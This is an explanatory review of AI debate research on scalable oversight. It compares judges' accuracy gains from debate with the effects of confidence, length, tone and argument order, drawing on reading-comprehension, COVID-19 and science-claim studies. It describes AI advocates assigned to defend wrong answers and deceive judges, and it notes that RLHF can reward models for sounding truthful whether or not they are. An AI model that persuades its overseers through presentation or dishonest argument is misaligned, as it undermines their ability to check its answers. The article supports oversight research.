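# How the Effects of Presentation on Judges Compare in Size with the Accuracy Gains from AI Debate

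## What debate experiments and presentation studies measure

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than whoever is checking them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable language model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Researchers measure how often the judge picks correctly. Other studies measure how judges respond to an answer's presentation, including its confidence, length, layout and tone. Both kinds of study record a judge's verdict on an argument, but they use different units and comparisons, so their results can seldom be compared directly.

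### Why a weaker judge would oversee a stronger system

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once raters can't, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Using another model as the rater doesn't remove the difficulty, because the newest model needs supervision and the trusted models are older. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe a previous-generation model judging its successor as a natural way for development to go. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

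*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge decides which agent wins, and the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent could easily refute a lie.

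Irving and his co-authors use the board game Go to illustrate how a weak judge can cope. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's move, but can watch two professionals play on from it and count the score at the end. Similarly, a debate follows one line of dispute until it reaches a point small enough for the judge to check. They also offer an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to fast computation can settle the problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed answer. With two optimal debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is much larger. Irving and his co-authors meant this only as an analogy, and thought experiments were needed to find out whether people judge well enough. They worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear.

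### One debate, from question to verdict

Suppose a judge must decide whether the lighthouse keeper in a long story knew of the wreck before the letter came. Debater A argues that he knew, which is correct, and debater B argues that he didn't. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only what they write and short quotations that software has checked against the text.

B opens by quoting a passage where the letter shakes in the keeper's hand, and argues that the news must have shocked him. A quotes an earlier page, where the keeper counts out blankets for nine men. B replies that any keeper would have blankets ready. A then quotes the line after the shaking hand, which shows that the letter was about his sister's illness. The judge decides that the keeper knew, and the researchers, who have the answer key, score the verdict as correct. If only B had spoken, the judge would have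 had little evidence beyond the shaking hand.

This example has an information gap because the debaters can read decisive material that the judge cannot. Irving and his co-authors suggested such a gap because AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people, so greater knowledge had to stand in for better thinking. In their own test, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier was right on 59.4% of images when the six pixels were chosen at random and on 88.9% when the two opposing programs chose them. The debaters used only pixels, which have no tone and can't be padded, so presentation could not affect the result.

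Other experiments give the judge the same information as the debaters and rely on the debaters being more capable than the judge. Some also change the debaters' roles. In proposer–critic debate, one model proposes and defends an answer, a second model assesses it, and the judge decides whether the answer is right.

### What the debate result is compared with

The debate gain is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy under a comparison condition, in percentage points. Accuracy under debate means little without this comparison, and experimenters have used at least three such conditions.

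Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single advocate, the consultant, argues to the judge for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limit so that each round contained as much argument as in debate. They intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a dishonest expert facing a rater who can't check its claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

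A model in ordinary use, though, isn't wrong half the time. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed training the advocate to be as convincing as possible and letting it choose which answer to defend. If the truth is easier to argue for, such an advocate has reason to choose it. Most later experiments, including those in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), let the advocate choose but leave out the training. Recchia and colleagues remark that even this weaker version is difficult to beat reliably.

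The remaining comparison is the judge-alone baseline, which is the judge's accuracy with no advocate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, measured it in a separate condition where the judge model answered the question by itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked the same judges before and after the debate. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, which is partly why their baseline is near chance. The baseline is also near chance when judges lack information that the debaters have. Quanta Magazine reported that in one such experiment, model judges got 54% right without debate, where guessing would get 50%.

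Simple arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the advocate defends the right answer, *r* the chance that the judge believes it when it is right, and *w* the chance that the judge believes it when it is wrong. Then

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

A judge who always trusts the advocate has *r* = *w* = 1, so its accuracy is *p*, which is 50% under consultancy. Any judge who is equally likely to trust the advocate whether it is right or wrong also scores 50% there, because changing the level of trust gains as many correct answers as it loses. This matters in practice, since the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an influential experiment in which an AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the advocate instead chooses its own answer and is right on 90% of questions, the judge who always trusts it scores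 90% without judging any differently.

Suppose that debate brings this judge to 80%, and that the judge alone would manage 60%.

| Comparison condition | Accuracy there | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, advocate wrong half the time | 50% | +30 points |
| Judge alone | 60% | +20 points |
| Open consultancy, advocate right 90% of the time | 90% | −10 points |

The debates are the same in every row, but researchers disagree about which row matters. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that beating consultancy only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also object to the judge-alone baseline where there is an information gap, because that judge has less information. They illustrate a problem with open consultancy using a protocol called OpenTrust, in which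 the judge believes whatever the AI chooses to argue. OpenTrust would score very well with today's mostly truthful models, even though it involves no oversight. One of the experimenters who had used consultancy made much the same point in a reply to Roger. A judge who always defers to a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, so having the consultant argue for the right and wrong answers equally often makes it easier to see what the supervision itself adds.

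Both sides seem right about the question they are asking. Comparing debate with consultancy is a fair way to test whether an opponent protects the judge from an advocate who may be lying, but it is a poor guide to whether debate beats what people would otherwise do. A presentation bias that lowers accuracy by ten points would more than cancel a five-point gain from debate but leave most of a 30-point gain, so reports of a debate gain should always state the comparison condition.

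### What counts as a presentation effect

A presentation effect is a change in verdicts caused by how an argument is expressed while its evidence and correctness stay the same. For example, debater B could write the opening in several ways, with the shaking hand still the only evidence and B still wrong. B could change the confidence by writing that the news "may have" surprised the keeper or that it "unquestionably" did. B could change the length by making the point once or restating it for three paragraphs. Formatting includes headings, bold type and bullet points. Tone covers the remaining manner of the writing, such as warmth, indignation or professional jargon.

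The word "caused" is the difficult part of that definition. Even if winning arguments run longer than losing ones, length may not be the reason they win, because longer arguments may also contain more evidence. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from reward models, the programs that score outputs during training. If the negative texts in a data set also have more typos, comparing average scores can show a large effect of sentiment on a model whose scores don't depend on sentiment. The effect to measure is the change in score when only the feature in question changes.

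Tagging errors after the fact has the same limitation. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that judges got wrong and marked 8% of them, about two of some two dozen, as cases where rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge. Nobody can say whether plainer wording would have changed either verdict.

Experimenters therefore rewrite arguments. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used a language model to lengthen the worse answer in each pair by about half, with instructions to add redundant phrasing and restatements but no new facts or conclusions. To test style, it polished both answers, so only the length test gave one side an advantage. Models asked to change one feature of a text tend to tidy up others too. To deal with this, Reber and colleagues change the feature, then change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both include the incidental tidying, so its effects roughly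 cancel.

A placebo can also help separate the effect of information from the effect of its format. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave model judges packets of facts about the research proposals they were scoring, and in other runs gave them packets in the same format but with irrelevant facts. The packets had only a small effect, which Zhang and Yang traced to the format. Without the irrelevant packets, it would have looked like an effect of the information.

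Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test within debate in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then regenerated one side's arguments in a manipulative style and left the other side's text unchanged. The regenerated side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which separates persuasion from correctness. The match with the definition is still loose in places. Their jargon version keeps the planned evidence and arguments, but their verbose version gives the longer side an additional supporting reason, so a shift in verdicts there could come from the length, the added reason, or both.

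### Units that do not convert by themselves

Most debate experiments report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Presentation studies more often report a win rate, the share of verdicts that go to the side with some feature. One can differ between two settings while the other stays the same. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that judges sided with an answer the AI had chosen for itself at least as often in open consultancy as in debate, while accuracy was about equal on tasks without an information gap. Readers can't infer accuracy from a 60% win rate for the longer argument unless they know how often the longer argument was wrong. The win rate also isn't evidence of a bias towards length if the longer arguments were better.

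Some studies report the share of verdicts that change in either direction when an argument is rewritten. The verdict shift is the change in the probability that the judge picks the side with the feature, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 20 verdicts in 100 change, 12 towards the rewritten side and 8 away from it, the verdict shift is only 4 percentage points. Some of the changes may also be noise, since a model judge can answer differently when asked the same question twice.

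Log-odds cause a subtler problem. The log-odds of a probability *P* is the natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), and statistical models of verdicts usually estimate effects on this scale. Liu and colleagues do so, and convert with

Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)],

where α is the log-odds that side A wins with no manipulation, β is the effect of the manipulation, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The half is there because moving the feature from side B to side A counts the shift twice. Take β = 0.4. In an even contest (α = 0) the shift is 9.9 points. Where side A already wins 90% of the time (α ≈ 2.2), the same β gives 3.6 points. Trends can even reverse between the scales. Say that an honest advocate's success rises from 80% to 99% with practice and a dishonest one's from 60% to 90%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 9, yet in log-odds it more than doubles, from about 1.0 to 2.4. Roger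 expected a pattern of this kind in the consultancy data.

Some studies report macro-F1 when correct and incorrect answers are unequal in number. An F1 score for one class of answers combines the share of that class the judge identifies with the share of the judge's assignments to that class that are right. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose it because a judge who defaults to one verdict can still score well on accuracy. Suppose 80 answers in 100 are correct. A judge who approves all of them is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.44. A judge who classifies 80% of each class correctly is also 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.74. A ten-point gain in macro-F1 could therefore accompany a large gain in accuracy or none. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 work on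 training, use another measure for unequal classes, the Matthews correlation coefficient. Zhang and Yang report shifts in standard deviations of a score, which can be converted into changes in verdicts only if one knows how close the competing answers were.

Percentage points of accuracy are the most practical common scale because most debate gains are already reported in them. Verdict shifts are also measured in percentage points, but a shift lowers accuracy when the favoured side is wrong and raises it when that side is right. Converting a shift into a change in accuracy therefore also requires the wrong-side share, the fraction of one-sided cases in which the wrong answer has the advantage. The main question is whether confidence, length, formatting or tone moves verdicts far enough, and often enough towards the wrong answer, to erase debate's gain over a named baseline or turn it into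 a loss. It also matters whether the experiments had enough judges and questions to detect this.

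## Accuracy gains when debaters can read a text the judge cannot

Debate first improved judges' accuracy on realistic questions in reading tests where the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. The stories come from QuALITY, a public set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction of about 5,000 words. For debate, researchers cut each question's four answers to two, the correct one and the wrong one that had most tempted earlier readers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Judges can't rely on general knowledge because the stories are obscure fiction. Experiments on these questions between 2022 and 2024 gave quite different results, depending on how much of the story the judge could see and what researchers compared debate with.

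### Two null results from 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to read stories and argue for assigned answers, about half of them wrong. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, and the writer supported it with one to three extracts of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if the answer was wrong. The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and they had 90 seconds per question. They saw only the story in one condition, the story and both writers' extracts in another, and the story, extracts and arguments in the third. Three workers judged each question in each condition. The released data cover 1,472 questions, which implies about 4,400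 judgments per condition.

On roughly half of the questions, both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story had found the wrong answer tempting. Accuracy on these was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. The order was the same for the remaining questions. Depending on the group of questions, adding the extracts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

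The workers leaned slightly towards longer arguments. Every ten extra words raised the chance that they chose an answer by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with how often they chose it when they saw only the story. The 500-character limit allows about 85 words, so an argument that filled it would gain roughly five points over one half as long. Some of that gain may be due to the extra content. Right and wrong arguments did not differ significantly in length, so any advantage from length would have helped both sides about equally.

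The null result may have arisen because neither writer could answer the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to add rebuttals. They tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment with access to the story. Judges could also abstain, and the first pay scheme made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. Under that scheme, judges got 74.8% right and 17.5% wrong when they saw the story and extracts, and 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. Under a second scheme, which rewarded abstaining below 75% confidence, they got 66.7% right without arguments and 64.7% with them, while the share of wrong answers hardly changed. None of these differences was significant, but with at most 16 judges the experiment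 could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

### Human debaters and GPT-4 in 2023

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. They scored higher for giving the right answer a high probability, and lost a little of that score for each extra round. Before the debates began, judges gave probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, so without hearing the debaters they would have been close to guessing.

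The researchers also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, replaced the human advocates. The judges were human throughout.

| Condition | Judgments | Accuracy | Average rounds | Characters per round | Newly quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 1,319 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 1,004 | 402 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 1,188 | 127 |
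| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 926 | 169 |

With human advocates, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). If the judgments were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 21 points. But they were not quite independent, because the same 19 people judged repeatedly and some questions came up more than once. Judges also differed a lot in skill, and the best two got all 36 of their debates right. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the gain was still barely significant (p = 0.0487), and the odds of a correct verdict in consultancy were about half those in debate.

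Another weakness is that the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. The best estimate is a ten-point gain, but the data fit a much smaller gain nearly as well.

With GPT-4 as the advocate, judges were two points less accurate in debate than in consultancy. The interval for this difference, roughly −15 to +11 points, includes the gain seen with human debaters. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy unusually easy to judge. It fooled the judge in 13% of the consultancies where it defended a wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants. It was also a weak debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates, and judges rated it much worse at answering its opponent.

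### Stronger model debaters in 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tried to make the model debaters more persuasive. For each speech, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote 16 candidates. The same model, without access to the story, then picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Consultants' speeches were produced the same way, and debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds.

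In the main human test, 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, each about a different story. They judged debates and consultancies, with and without asking questions themselves, and made about 240 judgments in each of the four versions. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The difference was significant both without the judge's questions (p = 0.001) and with them (p = 0.048). Pooling the results with and without the judge's questions, and treating every judgment as independent, gives a confidence interval for the difference of about 5 to 15 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because the judgments come from only 21 people and 47 questions, although each judge read a freshly generated transcript.

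Human judges with no advocate scored 60%, 28 points lower than judges who saw a debate. The no-advocate score came from a separate batch of 480 judgments on 24 other questions, so some of the gap could reflect differences in question difficulty. That effect is probably small, because accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92% across all the batches Khan and colleagues ran with GPT-4 debaters.

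GPT-4 Turbo, also tested as a judge, scored 48% alone, 54% after consultancy, 76% after debate, and 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and having the text, while consultancy closed about 13%. These figures come from the 47 questions in the human test, so the 76% has a standard error of about six points. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate again led to higher accuracy than consultancy or no help for every model judge tested.

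The table lists the debate gains from all four papers. The figures for the one-turn experiment cover only the questions whose wrong answer had tempted both kinds of reader, and those for the two-turn experiment cover only the first pay scheme.

| Experiment | Judges | Comparison condition | Accuracy there | Accuracy in debate | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 people | Story and extracts | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 points |
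| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 people | Story and extracts | 74.8% | 72.2% | −2.6 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people | Consultancy | 74% | 84% | +10 points |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Drawn from the same 19 people | Consultancy | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people | Consultancy | 78% | 88% | +10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people | Judge alone | 60% | 88% | +28 points |
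| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Consultancy | 54% | 76% | +22 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Judge alone | 48% | 76% | +28 points |

The gain over consultancy is more than twice as large for the model judge as for people because the model did so badly with a consultant. The model still judged debates less accurately than people did. A ten-point loss from presentation would cancel the whole human gain but less than half of the model's.

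Judges also became more accurate as Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters improved judges' accuracy.

### Why the early tests found nothing

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differed from the two null results: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't read the story. The later experiment by Khan and colleagues casts doubt on the first two. Human judges were equally accurate with and without asking questions, and model judges did best after only one or two rounds. The most likely explanation is therefore access to the story. Judges who can search the text need the debaters less, and those in the 2022 experiments were already right about 70% to 75% of the time.

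The choice of comparison matters too. In the 2022 study, judges who saw no arguments still saw passages picked by both writers. In the consultancy condition, a single advocate selects all the evidence. If the later researchers had compared debate with the debaters' quotations alone, they might also have found no gain, and one of Khan's side experiments supports this possibility.

### How quotations carry the gain

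In Khan's experiments, a debater marks each quotation, and a program labels it as verified if it exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Human judges see verified quotations in green and all others in yellow, and model judges get instructions to trust only the verified ones. A debater can therefore choose passages misleadingly, as B did in the lighthouse debate, but can't invent them. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a check, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

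To see how much this mattered, they ran debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both, using GPT-4 Turbo as debater and judge. Removing the quotations lowered accuracy, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Removing the arguments raised accuracy well above the level with both, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The same pattern held in consultancy. They kept the arguments in the main experiments because people find bare quotations unnatural to read.

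This agrees with the 2022 finding that extracts helped people and arguments did not, and it suggests that debate works here mainly by showing the judge the right passages. It doesn't show that style hurt accuracy, since prose also contains false claims and bad reasoning. It also doesn't show that the opponent is unnecessary, because the quotations came from two advocates looking for evidence on opposite sides.

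The amount quoted seems to matter less than who chooses the quotations. In Michael's experiment, new quotations made up about 40% of what human consultants wrote and 27% of what human debaters wrote. By the end, consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debates 3.5%, yet the debates produced better verdicts. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants have to quote heavily because the judge has little reason to believe anything else they write. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it.

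The benefit of verified quotations also depends on judges paying attention to the labels. At first, Khan's model judges accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. In a test on 150 questions, relabelling one side's genuine quotations as unverified did not change accuracy until the researchers rewrote the instructions. Human judges seem to have needed less prompting, as 81% of the 16 who answered a survey reported relying mostly on quotations.

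### What went wrong when judges erred

Both teams reread the sessions that judges got wrong and tagged each with one or more causes. In consultancy, the main problem was that judges failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage, which happened in 52% of the errors in Michael's human consultancies and 74% of those in Khan's. In debate, the most common problem was the honest side's poor choice of evidence, which accounted for 46% of errors in Michael's study and 67% in Khan's. Judges also overlooked clear arguments or evidence in 38% of the debate errors in Michael's study and 25% in Khan's.

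Style appears less often as a cause of error. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the errors, about three debates, to the judge relying on superficial behaviour. Even if none of these overlap with the two or so human debates lost to rhetoric, the total is about five debates out of 154, or about three points of accuracy, compared with a gain of ten points. This is only a rough estimate, given the limits of tagging errors after the fact. Khan's list of causes has no category for style or rhetoric, so it can't provide a second estimate.

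### Limits on length and tone

The rules of these experiments gave debaters little room to win through presentation. Michael's debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The team chose these limits after pilots in which people often didn't use up longer limits and struggled to make a complete argument within shorter ones.

Khan and colleagues limited length because their model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a new method made debaters better or just wordier. They asked debaters for about 100 words per speech and filtered out drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Consultants could use up to 300 words per speech. These limits kept every full transcript within 900 words. Each model judge also read every debate twice, with the answers in opposite positions, because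 the order affected its verdicts.

Tone was also similar on both sides. The two debaters were copies of one model with nearly identical instructions to use a "scholarly yet assertive tone" and omit closing summaries. Choosing the best of 16 drafts probably favoured persuasive wording, but it did so for both debaters. Michael told GPT-4 to use a casual tone and not to try to sound clever. His human debaters could write as they liked within the character limits.

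In one of the earlier batches, Khan and colleagues compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350. Human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% either way. Both debaters had the same limit, so this shows only that people can cope with longer debates, not what happens when the wrong side writes three times as much as the right one.

The gains in the table therefore come from debates with checked evidence and closely matched speeches. They don't show that debate is robust to one-sided differences in presentation, because the researchers removed most of those differences. A system that let debaters write at any length and in any style could easily do worse.

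### Results without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues also tried debate without an information gap, and it mostly failed. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate was less accurate than the best method of having the model answer directly on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Debate between GPT-4 debaters brought no improvement with a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. Khan and colleagues thought the judges of the time were too weak at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with better models.

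Later studies have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, a gain about the same as in the reading tests. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped weak model judges, whereas Carro and colleagues found that it helped people but not the weaker models.

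## Accuracy gains when the judge has no hidden text to learn about

A judge who can't read the story learns something from almost any genuine quotation, so the reading tests suited debate well. Future AI systems will probably surpass their supervisors in other ways too, such as mathematical reasoning and factual knowledge, so researchers have also tried debate on questions where no decisive text is hidden from the judge. Human judges were still more accurate with two debaters than with a single advocate. For model judges, the result depends on the model, the task and the baseline, and several models were less accurate after reading a debate than before.

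### The first broad tests

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with weaker models as judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy, but results were mixed when debate was compared with the judge answering alone. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate added little, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues think this pattern fits the idea that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Kenton and colleagues also suggested that training could be part of the problem, since models fine-tuned to answer questions directly may have little practice at judging debates.

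### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers collected 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question either. Half of the 68 people recruited held mainstream views about the pandemic. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. There was still some information gap, because the advocates had a pool of web pages to cite, some of them misinformation, and the judges saw only what the advocates chose to use.

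Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before debate to 70.1% afterward, but fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The debate judges finished ten points higher than the consultancy judges, but they also started about two points higher, so the change in accuracy was about eight points better with debate.

There were 448 sessions of each kind. The ten-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points if the sessions were independent, but the same people judged repeatedly. A more serious problem is that the team ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a stronger group with more practice. The rise of 6.9 points within the debate sessions doesn't depend on comparing the two groups, although careful people may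 also get more out of a debate. Seven or eight points seems a safer estimate than ten.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and only the first was significant. A direct test found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.13), so these results don't show that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

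Across the published rows combined, the judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the 218 sessions where it was right and in 63% of the 230 where it was wrong. Putting these rates into the earlier formula for accuracy under consultancy gives an estimate for an advisor that picks its own side. If the advisor were right 70% of the time, these judges would score about 70%, level with debate. If it were right 90% of the time, they would score 79%. The calculation assumes that people would trust the new advisor exactly as much as the old one, which is doubtful, but it suggests that the gain from debate would disappear if the advisor were even moderately reliable.

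Emotional rhetoric played little part in these sessions, although the consultant's instructions invited it. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the arguments by strategy, and both detected the use of conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates. They rarely found stories, appeals to empathy or attempts to build rapport.

A later version of the study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adds people's judgments of climate claims. Its abstract reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 gain was 10 points, so the climate gain was about 4.

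The COVID-19 experiment also used models as judges. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debate, about the same as people. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 70.7%, 19 points higher than in consultancy. GPT-4o did best, at 78.5%, when the researchers gave both it and the debaters the background and beliefs of one of the human participants.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defend them in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so the judgments are independent, unlike those in the earlier experiments.

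Among the 92 people who judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate.

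The 16-point rise is probably too high as a general estimate, partly because this group started so low. In two more groups in the study, people judged a debate individually before discussing it with others. The published percentages correspond to 127 people whose accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, and 105 whose accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. After the debate, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a net gain of ten points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 16).

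The comparison with consultancy is much less certain. In the main groups, final accuracy was nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, but with 92 and 80 people the interval runs from about −6 to +24 points. The groups also differed at the start, when 45 of the 92 people in the debate group and 32 of the 80 in the consultancy group held a mistaken general belief about the subject.

People with a mistaken general belief gained the most, going from 20% to 44% accuracy, though they were still wrong more often than right. Those with a correct general belief went from 62% to 70%. Debate helped mostly by partly correcting a misconception, but a judge who is right 58% of the time is still a poor judge. By comparison, people in the reading tests reached 84% and 88%.

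### Models that mostly know the answers already

The results were very different when models judged the same debates. Most of the models already knew many of the answers, since the facts were probably in their training data. Each model judged about 100 questions twice, with the two sides in the opposite order the second time.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
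| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 points |

Only two of these changes were significant: the rise for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and the fall for Gemma, a small open model from Google. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 came close (p = 0.068). Of GPT-5.2's 198 verdicts, 13 changed from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong. The average change across the five larger models is almost zero, so GPT-5.2's gain is weak evidence that debate helps larger models.

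Claude Sonnet 4 is the only one of these models that Carro and colleagues also tested with a consultant. Its accuracy was 84.4% when it judged alone, about six points lower with debate, and 76.6% with a consultant, so debate left it about two points more accurate than consultancy did. Most of the loss seems to come from hearing any advocate at all.

The losses among the three small open models came largely from the order of the arguments. Llama, Meta's model, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Changing only the order moved each model's accuracy by about 40 points, more than any debate gain measured in these experiments. When the correct side came first, debate raised Llama's accuracy above its starting level, so a study that always used that order would have reported a clear benefit.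 Carro and colleagues found no such sensitivity in Claude Sonnet 4.

To get model judges that start out wrong about half the time, as people did, the researchers also instructed each model to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, so the debate tended to reinforce whatever Claude had been told. This is hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. The result may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

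Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That would explain why people gained from these debates and most models didn't, and why GPT-4 Turbo gained so much in the reading tests, where it couldn't have known the story.

### Code, logic puzzles and mathematics

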